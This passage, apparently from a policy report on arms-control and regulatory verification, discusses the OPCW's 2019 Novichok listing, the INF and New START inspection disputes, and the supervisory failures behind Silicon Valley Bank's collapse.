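3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends that the members adopt or reject it.
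4. Members then have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands, so silence counts as consent.
5. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. The Conference treats it as a matter of substance, which means that it looks for consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.
6. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period. Members do not have to ratify it.

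Without an objection, the process should take about a year. An objection can delay the change until the Conference meets, but one state cannot block it if two-thirds of the others vote for it. A later draft treaty on AI borrows this procedure.

Members cannot use the simplified procedure to change some subjects, including the rules for short-notice inspections on suspicion and parts of the annex that protects confidential information. They can add a poison to the schedules fairly easily, but they need a full amendment to give inspectors more intrusive rights in those inspections.

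### From Salisbury to the first change

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. Two police officers were also affected. Britain told the Council that Russia was very probably involved, and Russia denied it. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. At the end of June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

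On 4 April Guatemala asked whether the OPCW might need to use Article XV. Two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft a change to the schedules. Kelle notes that the governments asking for this had not fully grasped that the staff could not start the procedure, which required a formal proposal from a member. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than six months after Guatemala's question. It covered two families of Novichok agents. Russia followed on 30 November with a package of five additions.

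The dates below come from Kelle's chronology and from OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

| Step | Time limit | American, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's assessment | 60 days | 14 December 2018 (59 days) | 29 January 2019 (60 days) |
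| Council's recommendation | 90 days | Adopt, 14 January 2019 (90 days) | Reject, 25 February 2019 (87 days) |
| Objection | 90 days after the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 (85 days) | Burundi, 9 April 2019 (43 days) |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, without the fifth part |
| Entry into force | 180 days after the announcement on 10 December 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

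The two sides disagreed about how broadly to define the families. By Kelle's count, the American, Canadian and Dutch definitions covered about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, even leaving out some kinds of variation, while Russia's definitions of the same families covered seven. Russia argued that the broad definitions might include substances of fairly low toxicity, but they also made it much harder for a weapons chemist to escape the list by altering an agent slightly.

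Russia also wanted to add another Novichok agent and two families of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth part of its package covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks, but the OPCW's staff found that the group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Canada's deputy representative told Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, that Russia refused to remove the group, and the Council rejected the whole package.

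Russia did not block the rival proposal in the Council in January, although it dissociated itself from the decision. In April it objected, which sent the proposal to the Conference. Burundi's objection did the same for Russia's package. Russia then suggested merging the two, but the sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed fifth part of its package, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

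The change took effect 600 days after the first formal proposal and 826 days after the Salisbury poisoning. Without an objection, it could have taken effect in about mid-October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. The text of the Additional Protocol alone had taken six years.

Several things helped the governments agree despite their poor relations. Russia denied ever having produced Novichoks, so it could give little reason for keeping them off the list. It also faced a possible vote at the Conference, and it got four of the five additions it proposed. Costanzi and Koblentz call the result a victory for diplomacy. Kelle is more cautious, because the change did not resolve members' deep divisions over Syria and over who had carried out the Salisbury attack.

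### What inspectors gained

From 7 June 2020, a state whose laboratories worked with the new Schedule 1 chemicals had to give the OPCW the location and a description of each laboratory and report each year on past and planned work. Inspectors would visit newly declared laboratories as soon as possible. States also had to report any transfer of these chemicals to another member. The OPCW added the chemicals to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify samples.

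The Convention set no deadlines for declaring activities that became reportable because a schedule changed, so the OPCW's staff adapted its existing deadlines. States joining the Convention have 30 days to declare existing Schedule 1 laboratories, but states had nearly four months, until 2 October 2020, to declare any unreported laboratory already working with the new chemicals. If inspectors later found work that a state should have reported, they would record the omission and ask for a corrected declaration.

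A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research or medicine, does not have to declare itself. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new schedule entries also do not require a state to declare a dismantled site. Their example is the branch of a state research institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. The Convention separately requires states to declare chemical weapons and the plants that produced them. Britain accused Russia of having failed for years to declare its programmes, an accusation that did not depend on the schedules.

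The new entries are most useful for making lawful research, such as work on antidotes and protective equipment, visible to inspectors. Like the Additional Protocol, they do less to expose a hidden weapons laboratory, but if inspectors find the agents, the listing makes the government's position harder to defend. Without it, the government could claim that it had no duty to report the agents and dispute their purpose.

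Adding chemicals to the list does not fund more inspections. In November 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that would restore industry inspections to 241 a year in 2027.

### What the list still leaves out

Costanzi and Koblentz found that the 2019 decisions left out a family of Novichoks that Mirzayanov had described. One of the new entries also covers only a single agent, not its close relatives. They recommended listing both families, as well as more carbamates, some of which are reportedly as potent as the nerve agent VX.

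In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. The OPCW reported that the agent was related to two of the new entries but not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a poison found in certain frogs, according to Радіо Свобода's *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян*, a Ukrainian-language report on the EU sanctions that followed. The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny* reports that Britain also imposed sanctions on two Russian research staff. Russia denies killing him. Epibatidine is not a Novichok and is not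 on the schedules, so adding every known Novichok to them would not have covered it. Using it to kill someone still breaches the Convention.

Costanzi and Koblentz's proposals would close known gaps, but longer lists have drawbacks. Naming an agent can help someone who wants to make it, which was one of the original reasons for leaving the Novichoks out. Broad definitions may also burden legitimate research. In August 2019 the US Department of Commerce asked companies how the proposed additions would affect their work in chemicals, biotechnology and medicine. The general ban avoids these problems because it names no specific chemicals, but inspectors can't use it to decide which laboratories to visit.

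Kelle recommended that members reaffirm the general ban at their review conference in May 2023 and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

### Asking questions outside the list

Members can investigate an unlisted chemical without changing a schedule. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The inspection therefore goes ahead unless the Council acts, whereas the IAEA's Board had to act to press North Korea to accept one.

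The inspected state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It negotiates what the inspectors may see within the site, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they reach the country before letting them in. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

The Navalny case shows why governments hesitate to request a challenge inspection. Russia first proposed a technical visit by the OPCW, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used a milder part of Article IX to put four formal questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions, and it accused several European governments of misusing the Convention. The next month 55 members repeated the request, but none asked for a challenge inspection. Kelle doubts that one would have proved who poisoned Navalny and is sure it would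 have deepened the divisions among members. An inspection that found nothing might also have helped Russia.

The OPCW also took up new questions in Syria by creating a Fact-Finding Mission to look into alleged chemical attacks, a team to examine gaps in Syria's declaration, and another to identify who had carried out attacks. The Convention does not explicitly provide for any of them, and Kelle notes that members accept them to different degrees. They kept these questions under investigation but could not force Syria to reveal what it had hidden.

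Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and promised to surrender its chemical weapons. In 2026, after a change of government, inspectors searched suspected sites with the new authorities' support. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The Convention had required Syria to declare the munitions all along, but the previous government had been less willing to let inspectors look.

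Members can also settle what the general ban means. The Convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether these included drugs that act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. At the 2021 Conference, members decided that using such drugs as aerosols was not a legitimate law-enforcement purpose. They could not reach consensus, so they voted, and Russia was among those opposed.

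The 2021 decision reinterpreted the treaty without adding chemicals to the schedules, so it gave inspectors nothing new to check. The 2019 change, by contrast, extended inspection to chemicals whose use as weapons was already illegal. The 2021 decision is also easier for opponents to contest, because they can argue, as Joyner does about the IAEA's Board, that a political body has no authority to decide what a treaty means for states that disagree.

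Some more recent efforts also work outside the schedules. In May 2026 a group of experts proposed categories for unlisted chemicals in the databases that inspectors use on site (OPCW, 2026). Such entries could help an inspector recognise an unlisted relative of a known agent, but they would not oblige any state to declare it. At the Conference in November 2026 the OPCW launched voluntary guidelines to help chemical companies check their customers and spot suspicious orders (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use*, 2026). Sellers may notice a purchase that would never appear in a government's declaration.

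Russia has gone further and called for a separate convention against chemical terrorism, according to Коммерсантъ's *Россия призвала к разработке конвенции против химического терроризма* (2026). The existing Convention does not mention terrorists. Within three months of the September 2001 attacks, its members set up a working group on terrorism without changing the text. A new treaty would need its own negotiations and would bind only the states that chose to join.

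## American and Russian missile treaties and weapons of a new kind

The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have outvoted Russia if it had held out against the new nerve-agent entries in 2019, but the United States' missile treaties with Moscow could be changed only if both governments agreed. The INF Treaty of 1987 and New START, signed in 2010, both scored high in the Uppsala ranking of verification. Both have since ended, and in each case the dispute was partly about Russian weapons that inspectors had no right to examine.

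### Inspections under the INF Treaty

According to the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), the INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles within certain ranges. Ballistic missiles coast along an arc after their engines burn out, while cruise missiles fly on wings like an aircraft. The ban applied to future models as well as existing ones, so the negotiators did not have to predict what engineers would build next.

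The inspection rights were much narrower than the ban. Inspectors arriving at short notice could visit only the bases and support sites each side had listed, not missile factories. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, for a total of 185.

The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one plant. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets had built the SS-20, the main Soviet missile the treaty banned. The plant still assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked similar. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes the 30 Soviet inspectors who moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which had made the American Pershing II.

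Any vehicle that could hold a banned ballistic missile, or its longest stage, had to leave by one gate, with one road and one railway line. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold either. If the host declared that a container held a permitted missile, inspectors could take an image of the contents. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a container opened and measure the missile.

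The inspectors at Votkinsk were checking for ballistic missiles. A cruise missile weighs a small fraction of what an SS-20 did, so they would have had no right to search a lorry carrying one if the whole load was too light to qualify for a search. The arrangement made sense in 1987, when the danger was that the factory might secretly ship SS-20s among its legal missiles.

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspection rights lasted 13 years from when the treaty took effect in June 1988. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that inspections ended in 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, but they were there under START I, which concerned long-range missiles.

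### The accusation over the 9M729

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats argued that Russia had used the two sets of tests to develop a missile that could fly the banned distance from a mobile launcher on land.

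Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and the missile's container in Moscow. American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not prove the missile's range. Russia also made accusations, the best known being that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

The Americans had a reasonable objection to the display. Under the treaty, a new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance its owner had tested it, which the other side could often observe, but a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. To check that, an inspector would have needed to know the size of the fuel tank and how quickly the engine burned fuel, and nobody can measure either from outside a closed container.

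The inspections that ended in 2001 would probably not have settled the dispute over the 9M729 missile. American monitors were still at the Votkinsk gate in the late 2000s, when flight tests began by the American account, but the missile came from Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. Short-notice inspectors could have visited only listed sites. A new right to examine cruise missiles might have helped, though mainly by giving the United States evidence it could show to others. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but officials would not publish enough of the evidence to convince doubters.

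The two sides could have agreed on such a right through the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either side asked and could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The commission met in 2016 and 2017 but made no progress, and neither side could impose an inspection on the other.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that he cited Russia's violation as a key reason. He also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

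### New types and new kinds under New START

New START limited the weapons that the United States and Russia could use to strike each other's homeland. It capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 1,550 warheads in total. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check its declarations.

The treaty covered any new model of long-range ballistic missile, submarine-launched missile or heavy bomber automatically, without an amendment. The side that built such a "new type" had to exhibit it to the other side, and new missiles came under the limits as soon as they left the factory.

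A weapon of a "new kind" was one of strategic range that did not fit New START's categories. Article V of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the official text, gave a party that believed such a weapon was emerging "the right to raise the question" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission was made up of American and Russian officials who met in Geneva, normally at least twice a year, and kept their discussions confidential.

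The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, says the clause on new kinds of weapons was there "only for emphasis", because either side could already put any concern on the Commission's agenda. If the two sides disagreed about a weapon, its owner had to try to resolve the issue in the Commission but could deploy the weapon in the meantime.

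New START's loose wording on new kinds of strategic arms suited the United States in 2010, because it was developing long-range weapons with non-nuclear warheads and did not want them to count under the treaty. During the negotiations, its delegation stated that it would not regard such systems as new kinds of strategic arms if they fell outside the treaty's definitions. A clause strong enough to stop a future Russian weapon would also have let Russia delay American ones.

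### What the Commission could decide

The Commission could change technical parts of the treaty's Protocol, the long document of definitions and procedures, but not the parties' substantive rights or obligations. According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (State Department Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010), the two sides could negotiate an amendment in the Commission, but it would then need the Senate's consent, which takes a two-thirds vote. The Russian parliament would have had to approve it too.

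The Commission could also "resolve questions" about how the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. It is unclear how useful this power was. The two delegations could have agreed that a borderline weapon met an existing definition. But if a weapon clearly met none of them, counting it would have changed what each side had to limit, and that required an amendment.

The Pentagon has published eight agreements that the Bilateral Consultative Commission signed between February 2012 and October 2017. One moved the deadline for an annual discussion of missile test data from 65 to 120 days into the year. Another gave inspectors an additional check that the cover over the warheads on an American Trident missile was within three centimetres of its usual position. A third revised the list of American radiation detectors and required that any detector found able to measure anything except neutrons leave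 the country, because other readings might reveal secrets about a warhead's design.

These agreements show that the Commission could solve practical problems, including sensitive ones, while relations were poor. It signed three of the eight after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. None of the eight added a new kind of weapon or a new place to inspect.

### The weapons of March 2018

On 1 March 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons in a televised speech. Five of them raised questions about New START.

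| Weapon | What it is | Position under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that a long-range missile releases at very high speed and that steers towards its target | Counted, because it flew on a missile already listed in the treaty |
| Sarmat | A heavy, silo-based, long-range ballistic missile | Counted as a new type |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean | Outside the definitions |
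| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered, ground-launched cruise missile with almost unlimited range | Outside the definitions |
| Kinzhal | A shorter-range ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft | Outside the definitions, since the aircraft was not a heavy bomber |

Russia accepted that New START covered Avangard and Sarmat. It showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019 and notified Washington before Sarmat's first full flight test in April 2022. The treaty's general definitions extended its rules to these new weapons, as the IAEA's definition of nuclear material had extended safeguards to new reactors.

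New START defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which Russia's Avangard glider does not. The treaty still covered Avangard because Russia mounted it on the RS-18, an old missile that the treaty named. If Avangard had been mounted on a new rocket built only to launch gliders, Russia could have argued that the treaty did not cover it, citing the American position of 2010 in support.

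Neither treaty covered Burevestnik. The INF Treaty covered ground-launched cruise missiles only up to 5,500 kilometres, and at longer ranges New START covered only ballistic missiles and bombers. The negotiators saw no need to ban ground-launched cruise missiles that could cross an ocean, because neither side had any in service.

Russian officials argued that Poseidon, Burevestnik and Kinzhal matched none of the treaty's categories, so adding them would require an amendment. The officials were willing to discuss these weapons in broader talks that also covered American missile defences. Russia was right about the wording, but the American case rested on the treaty's purpose, since Poseidon and Burevestnik could deliver a nuclear weapon to an American city just as a listed missile could. This argument was weaker for Kinzhal, a regional weapon that Russia has since used against Ukraine with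 conventional warheads.

The Commission met in private, so outsiders cannot tell how hard American officials pressed the point. However often they raised it, Article V guaranteed them only a discussion. It gave inspectors no right to look at Poseidon, and Russia could refuse any proposal to count it.

### Whether to extend the treaty

New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless the two sides extended it by up to five years. On the American side, an extension needed only an exchange of diplomatic notes and no Senate vote, so keeping the existing monitoring rules was much easier than adding a new one.

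The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the debate that followed. In 2019 two senior Trump administration officials complained to the Senate that the treaty did not cover Russia's new weapons or its shorter-range nuclear arms. Some analysts wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count the new systems. Others wanted to let the treaty lapse because they thought Russia wanted limits on American forces and would make concessions in a new agreement to get them. Supporters of extension replied that most of the new weapons would not be in service until the late 2020s, so the two sides could keep inspections and limits while they negotiated.

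The Trump administration sought a wider agreement that included China and then, in late 2020, a short extension of New START, but got neither. In February 2021 the Biden administration agreed with Russia to extend the treaty unchanged for the full five years.

Neither camp's plan for bringing in the new weapons has worked. The extension preserved the numerical limits and, for two years, the exchange of data, but no talks on Poseidon or Burevestnik produced anything before relations collapsed. The tougher strategy was little better, since Russia had not accepted the terms offered in 2020 even though the treaty was months from expiring.

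### How the talks stopped

Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the Commission did not meet after October 2021, Russia formally halted inspections in August 2022, and in January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to allow inspections or attend Commission meetings.

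Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice but did not mention suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but this had no practical effect. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits, although neither could now send inspectors to check.

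The Commission stopped meeting because of a dispute over Ukraine, not over new weapons. It was supposed to discuss new kinds of arms, but it depended on the same political consent as the rest of the treaty, and it had not met for four years when Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. A stronger clause, with a deadline for decisions or a right to inspect doubtful weapons, would also have stopped working.

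In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits, without inspections, for a year after the treaty expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 after 15 years in force.

### The position in December 2026

No agreement has replaced New START. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Коммерсантъ reported that Washington still wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should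 have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. One sentence in their declaration, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention limits or inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable.

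The promised dialogue would include China, which was never part of New START. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. Trump said it would be hard for him to make the large American reductions China had asked for. American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's missile bases since early 2020.

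## Bank examinations, stress tests and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Unlike Russia, which could end American inspections by refusing to admit the inspectors, a bank in the United States cannot turn examiners away. Federal law lets them look into all of its affairs without saying in advance what they expect to find. Since 2009 the largest banks have also faced a stress test, in which the regulator estimates how much each bank would lose in the same written scenario. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, mainly because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors could withdraw their money at once. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk. The bank had not yet taken the stress test, which in any case assumed that interest rates would fall.

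### An open question and a closed one

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, is one of three federal bank supervisors. Its examiners rate a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market prices. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and liquidity is the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. When examiners want a bank to fix a problem, they issue a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a version that demands immediate action. The Fed's table of open findings at SVB includes problems with the bank's loan grading, lending procedures and liquidity management.

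Examiners ask open questions but normally keep the answers secret. Supervisors broke with that practice during the financial crisis, when investors could not tell which banks would survive. They reviewed the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time, between late February and 7 May 2009, according to a speech by the Fed's chairman, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke 2009). GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the exercise as part of the government's bank rescue, meant to test whether each firm had enough capital for a severe downturn. The Federal Reserve (2009) published the findings because it believed greater clarity would restore confidence. Investors could compare the banks because supervisors had asked all of them the same question.

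After the crisis, Congress told the Fed to set stricter standards for large banks, and the stress test became annual. The Fed publishes scenarios covering 28 economic variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, over 13 quarters. It then estimates each bank's losses, income and remaining capital. The results under the severe scenario set part of each bank's capital requirement, so a bank that would lose more must hold more capital.

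The rules originally applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed include banks above $100 billion. The Fed did so in 2019 and tested the smaller banks in that group every other year.

### What the scenarios assumed about interest rates

The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) described a deep recession in which unemployment rose to 10 per cent, share prices fell by 55 per cent and commercial property lost nearly 40 per cent of its value. Inflation also fell, and interest rates stayed low. The scenario reflected a view of risk drawn from the 2008 crisis, in which borrowers stop repaying and the assets behind their loans lose value.

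The economy moved in the opposite direction, and interest rates rose. The Fed's baseline scenario, which is close to the average private forecast, did not include that rise either.

| | End of 2021, actual | End of 2022, severe scenario | End of 2022, baseline scenario | End of 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
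| Unemployment | 4.2% | 9.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023) came out a month before SVB failed, when short-term rates had risen by almost four percentage points in a year. Its severe scenario assumed that they would drop back to 0.1 per cent by the third quarter of 2023, and that the 10-year rate would fall from 3.9 to 0.8 per cent.

The Fed's 2022 test did include rising rates on government debt, but only in a separate shock for banks with large trading operations. That shock applied to trading positions and some other holdings that banks value at market prices. In 2023 the Fed reversed it, so rates fell there too.

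### How one scenario can hide the opposite danger

Suppose a bank holds long-dated bonds worth 100 and has capital of 8. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, because an old bond that pays 1.5 per cent is worth less once new ones pay 4 per cent. Duration measures how strongly the price reacts. A bond with a duration of 6 loses about 6 per cent of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, and gains about as much for each point they fall:

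change in value ≈ −(duration) × (change in rates) × (value of the bonds)

If rates fall by 1 point, the bonds gain 6 × 0.01 × 100 = 6, and the bank's capital rises from 8 to 14. If rates rise by 4 points, the bonds lose 6 × 0.04 × 100 = 24, and the capital of 8 becomes a shortfall of 16. This straight-line estimate overstates large losses, and a more exact figure would be about 21, but the bank is still insolvent. A rise of 1.33 points would use up all the capital. Long-term rates rose by 2.3 points in 2022, which would have cost this bank about 14.

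A test that assumes falling rates makes such a bank look safer than it is, because the gain on its bonds offsets losses elsewhere. If the bank starts with 8 in capital, gains 6 on its bonds and loses 5 on bad loans, it ends the test with 9, more than it had at the start. The Federal Reserve (2023) reported a similar effect in its June 2023 results, three months after SVB failed. The largest banks had entered the test with large unrealised losses on their securities, which then gained value because the scenario assumed lower rates. On average, this made the fall in those banks' capital somewhat smaller.

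Accounting rules can also hide the loss. A bank that keeps a bond until it matures gets its money back, so many banks did not have to deduct such losses from the capital they reported to regulators. The bank in the example could keep reporting capital of 8 until withdrawals forced it to sell. At the end of 2022 SVB's parent company reported a main capital ratio of 12.1 per cent. The Federal Reserve calculated that the ratio would have been 10.4 per cent if the company had counted losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale. That figure still excludes losses on the many bonds the company held outside that category.

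### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers had plenty of cash, and put much of their deposits into long-dated securities. Most of the deposits were above the government insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

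SVB had set a limit on how much value it could lose if interest rates rose, but the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure found that it had exceeded the limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to the latest breach by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which improved the figures without reducing the risk. That autumn, when SVB was failing its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals, they adopted milder assumptions for that test too.

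Silicon Valley Bank's managers worried more about falling interest rates than rising ones, because a fall would have reduced the bank's income from lending. Between March and July 2022 they removed all the bank's hedges, the contracts that protected it against rising rates. The Fed's official scenario also assumed that rates would fall, so an early stress test might have encouraged their mistake.

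On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together these sums came to about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Nobody had planned for a run this fast. Wachovia, which failed in 2008, had lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days. The losses on SVB's bonds, however, had built up over a year and were publicly visible.

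### When SVB would have faced its first stress test

SVB passed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but transition periods in the rules delayed its first Fed stress test until 2024. Under the rules in force before 2019, it would have taken the test every year from 2020.

Applying the stress test to more banks would have included SVB earlier, but the test's fixed scenarios would probably not have revealed the problem. The Virginia Bankers Association, which had an interest in defending the looser rules, pointed out that the test concentrated on broad economic scenarios, while SVB failed because of interest rates and a narrow group of customers. The scenarios used in 2022 and 2023 support that argument.

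Other parts of the old rules might have helped more. SVB would have had to count losses on its available-for-sale bonds. In December 2022 it would have been about $8 billion short of the required stock of easily sold assets. It would also have had to run its own stress tests of its particular weaknesses. The Fed cautions that SVB might have restructured its business to avoid the stricter rules.

### What the examiners knew about interest rates

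The examiners did not depend on the official scenario. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, sets out what they saw of the bank's interest-rate risk and what they did about it:

| Date | What examiners saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations for 2020 and 2021 | The bank was exceeding its own limits and barely tested its models | Gave written advice or spoken comments, but no formal finding |
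| January 2022 | The bank planned to assume that deposits would stay longer, contrary to its experience | Recorded no concern |
| April 2022 | The bank's own assessment showed too few scenarios and poor data | Recorded no concern and left their plans for the year unchanged |
| During 2022 | They discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk | Put it off until the third quarter of 2023 |
| October and November 2022 | Income from interest was falling although the bank's model had predicted a rise | Issued one formal finding and planned to lower the rating |

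Supervisors had not sent SVB the lower rating when the bank failed. On 14 February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's Board on the effects of rising interest rates and named SVB as a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

The delay had several causes. While SVB was smaller, a single examiner reviewed its interest-rate risk and investments, sometimes along with other subjects, in two or three weeks. The Fed cut its planned supervision hours at SVB by over 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing quickly. In 2021 a larger team took over and found serious weaknesses in liquidity and management. It chose to deal with those before interest rates, which was defensible. But it had also inherited a satisfactory rating and felt it needed more evidence to change it.

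Supervisors were slow to act even after they had made formal findings. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to address its main weaknesses, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

### Inaction more than a lack of powers

SVB clearly shows two of the three ways a regime can miss a danger. Examiners had the authority to study its interest-rate risk in depth but did not do so in time, and when they found weaknesses, they and their superiors were slow to make the bank fix them. Even the Virginia bankers, who opposed stricter rules, accepted that the Fed had kept its power to examine banks of SVB's size closely after the 2018 law. The Fed's inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked harder at the danger from rising rates (Federal Reserve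 OIG, 2023).

The limits of the stress test mattered less, because supervisors could have worked out from their existing records what a better scenario would have shown. The economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that banks' quarterly reports included the market value of the bonds they meant to hold to maturity, so finding the losses required no special investigation.

According to the Fed's review, staff also felt pressure from 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them. No formal policy required this, but they gathered more evidence than before and sometimes took no action. Examiners kept the same legal powers but could do less with them in practice, much as the IAEA's right to special inspections became harder to use the longer it went unused.

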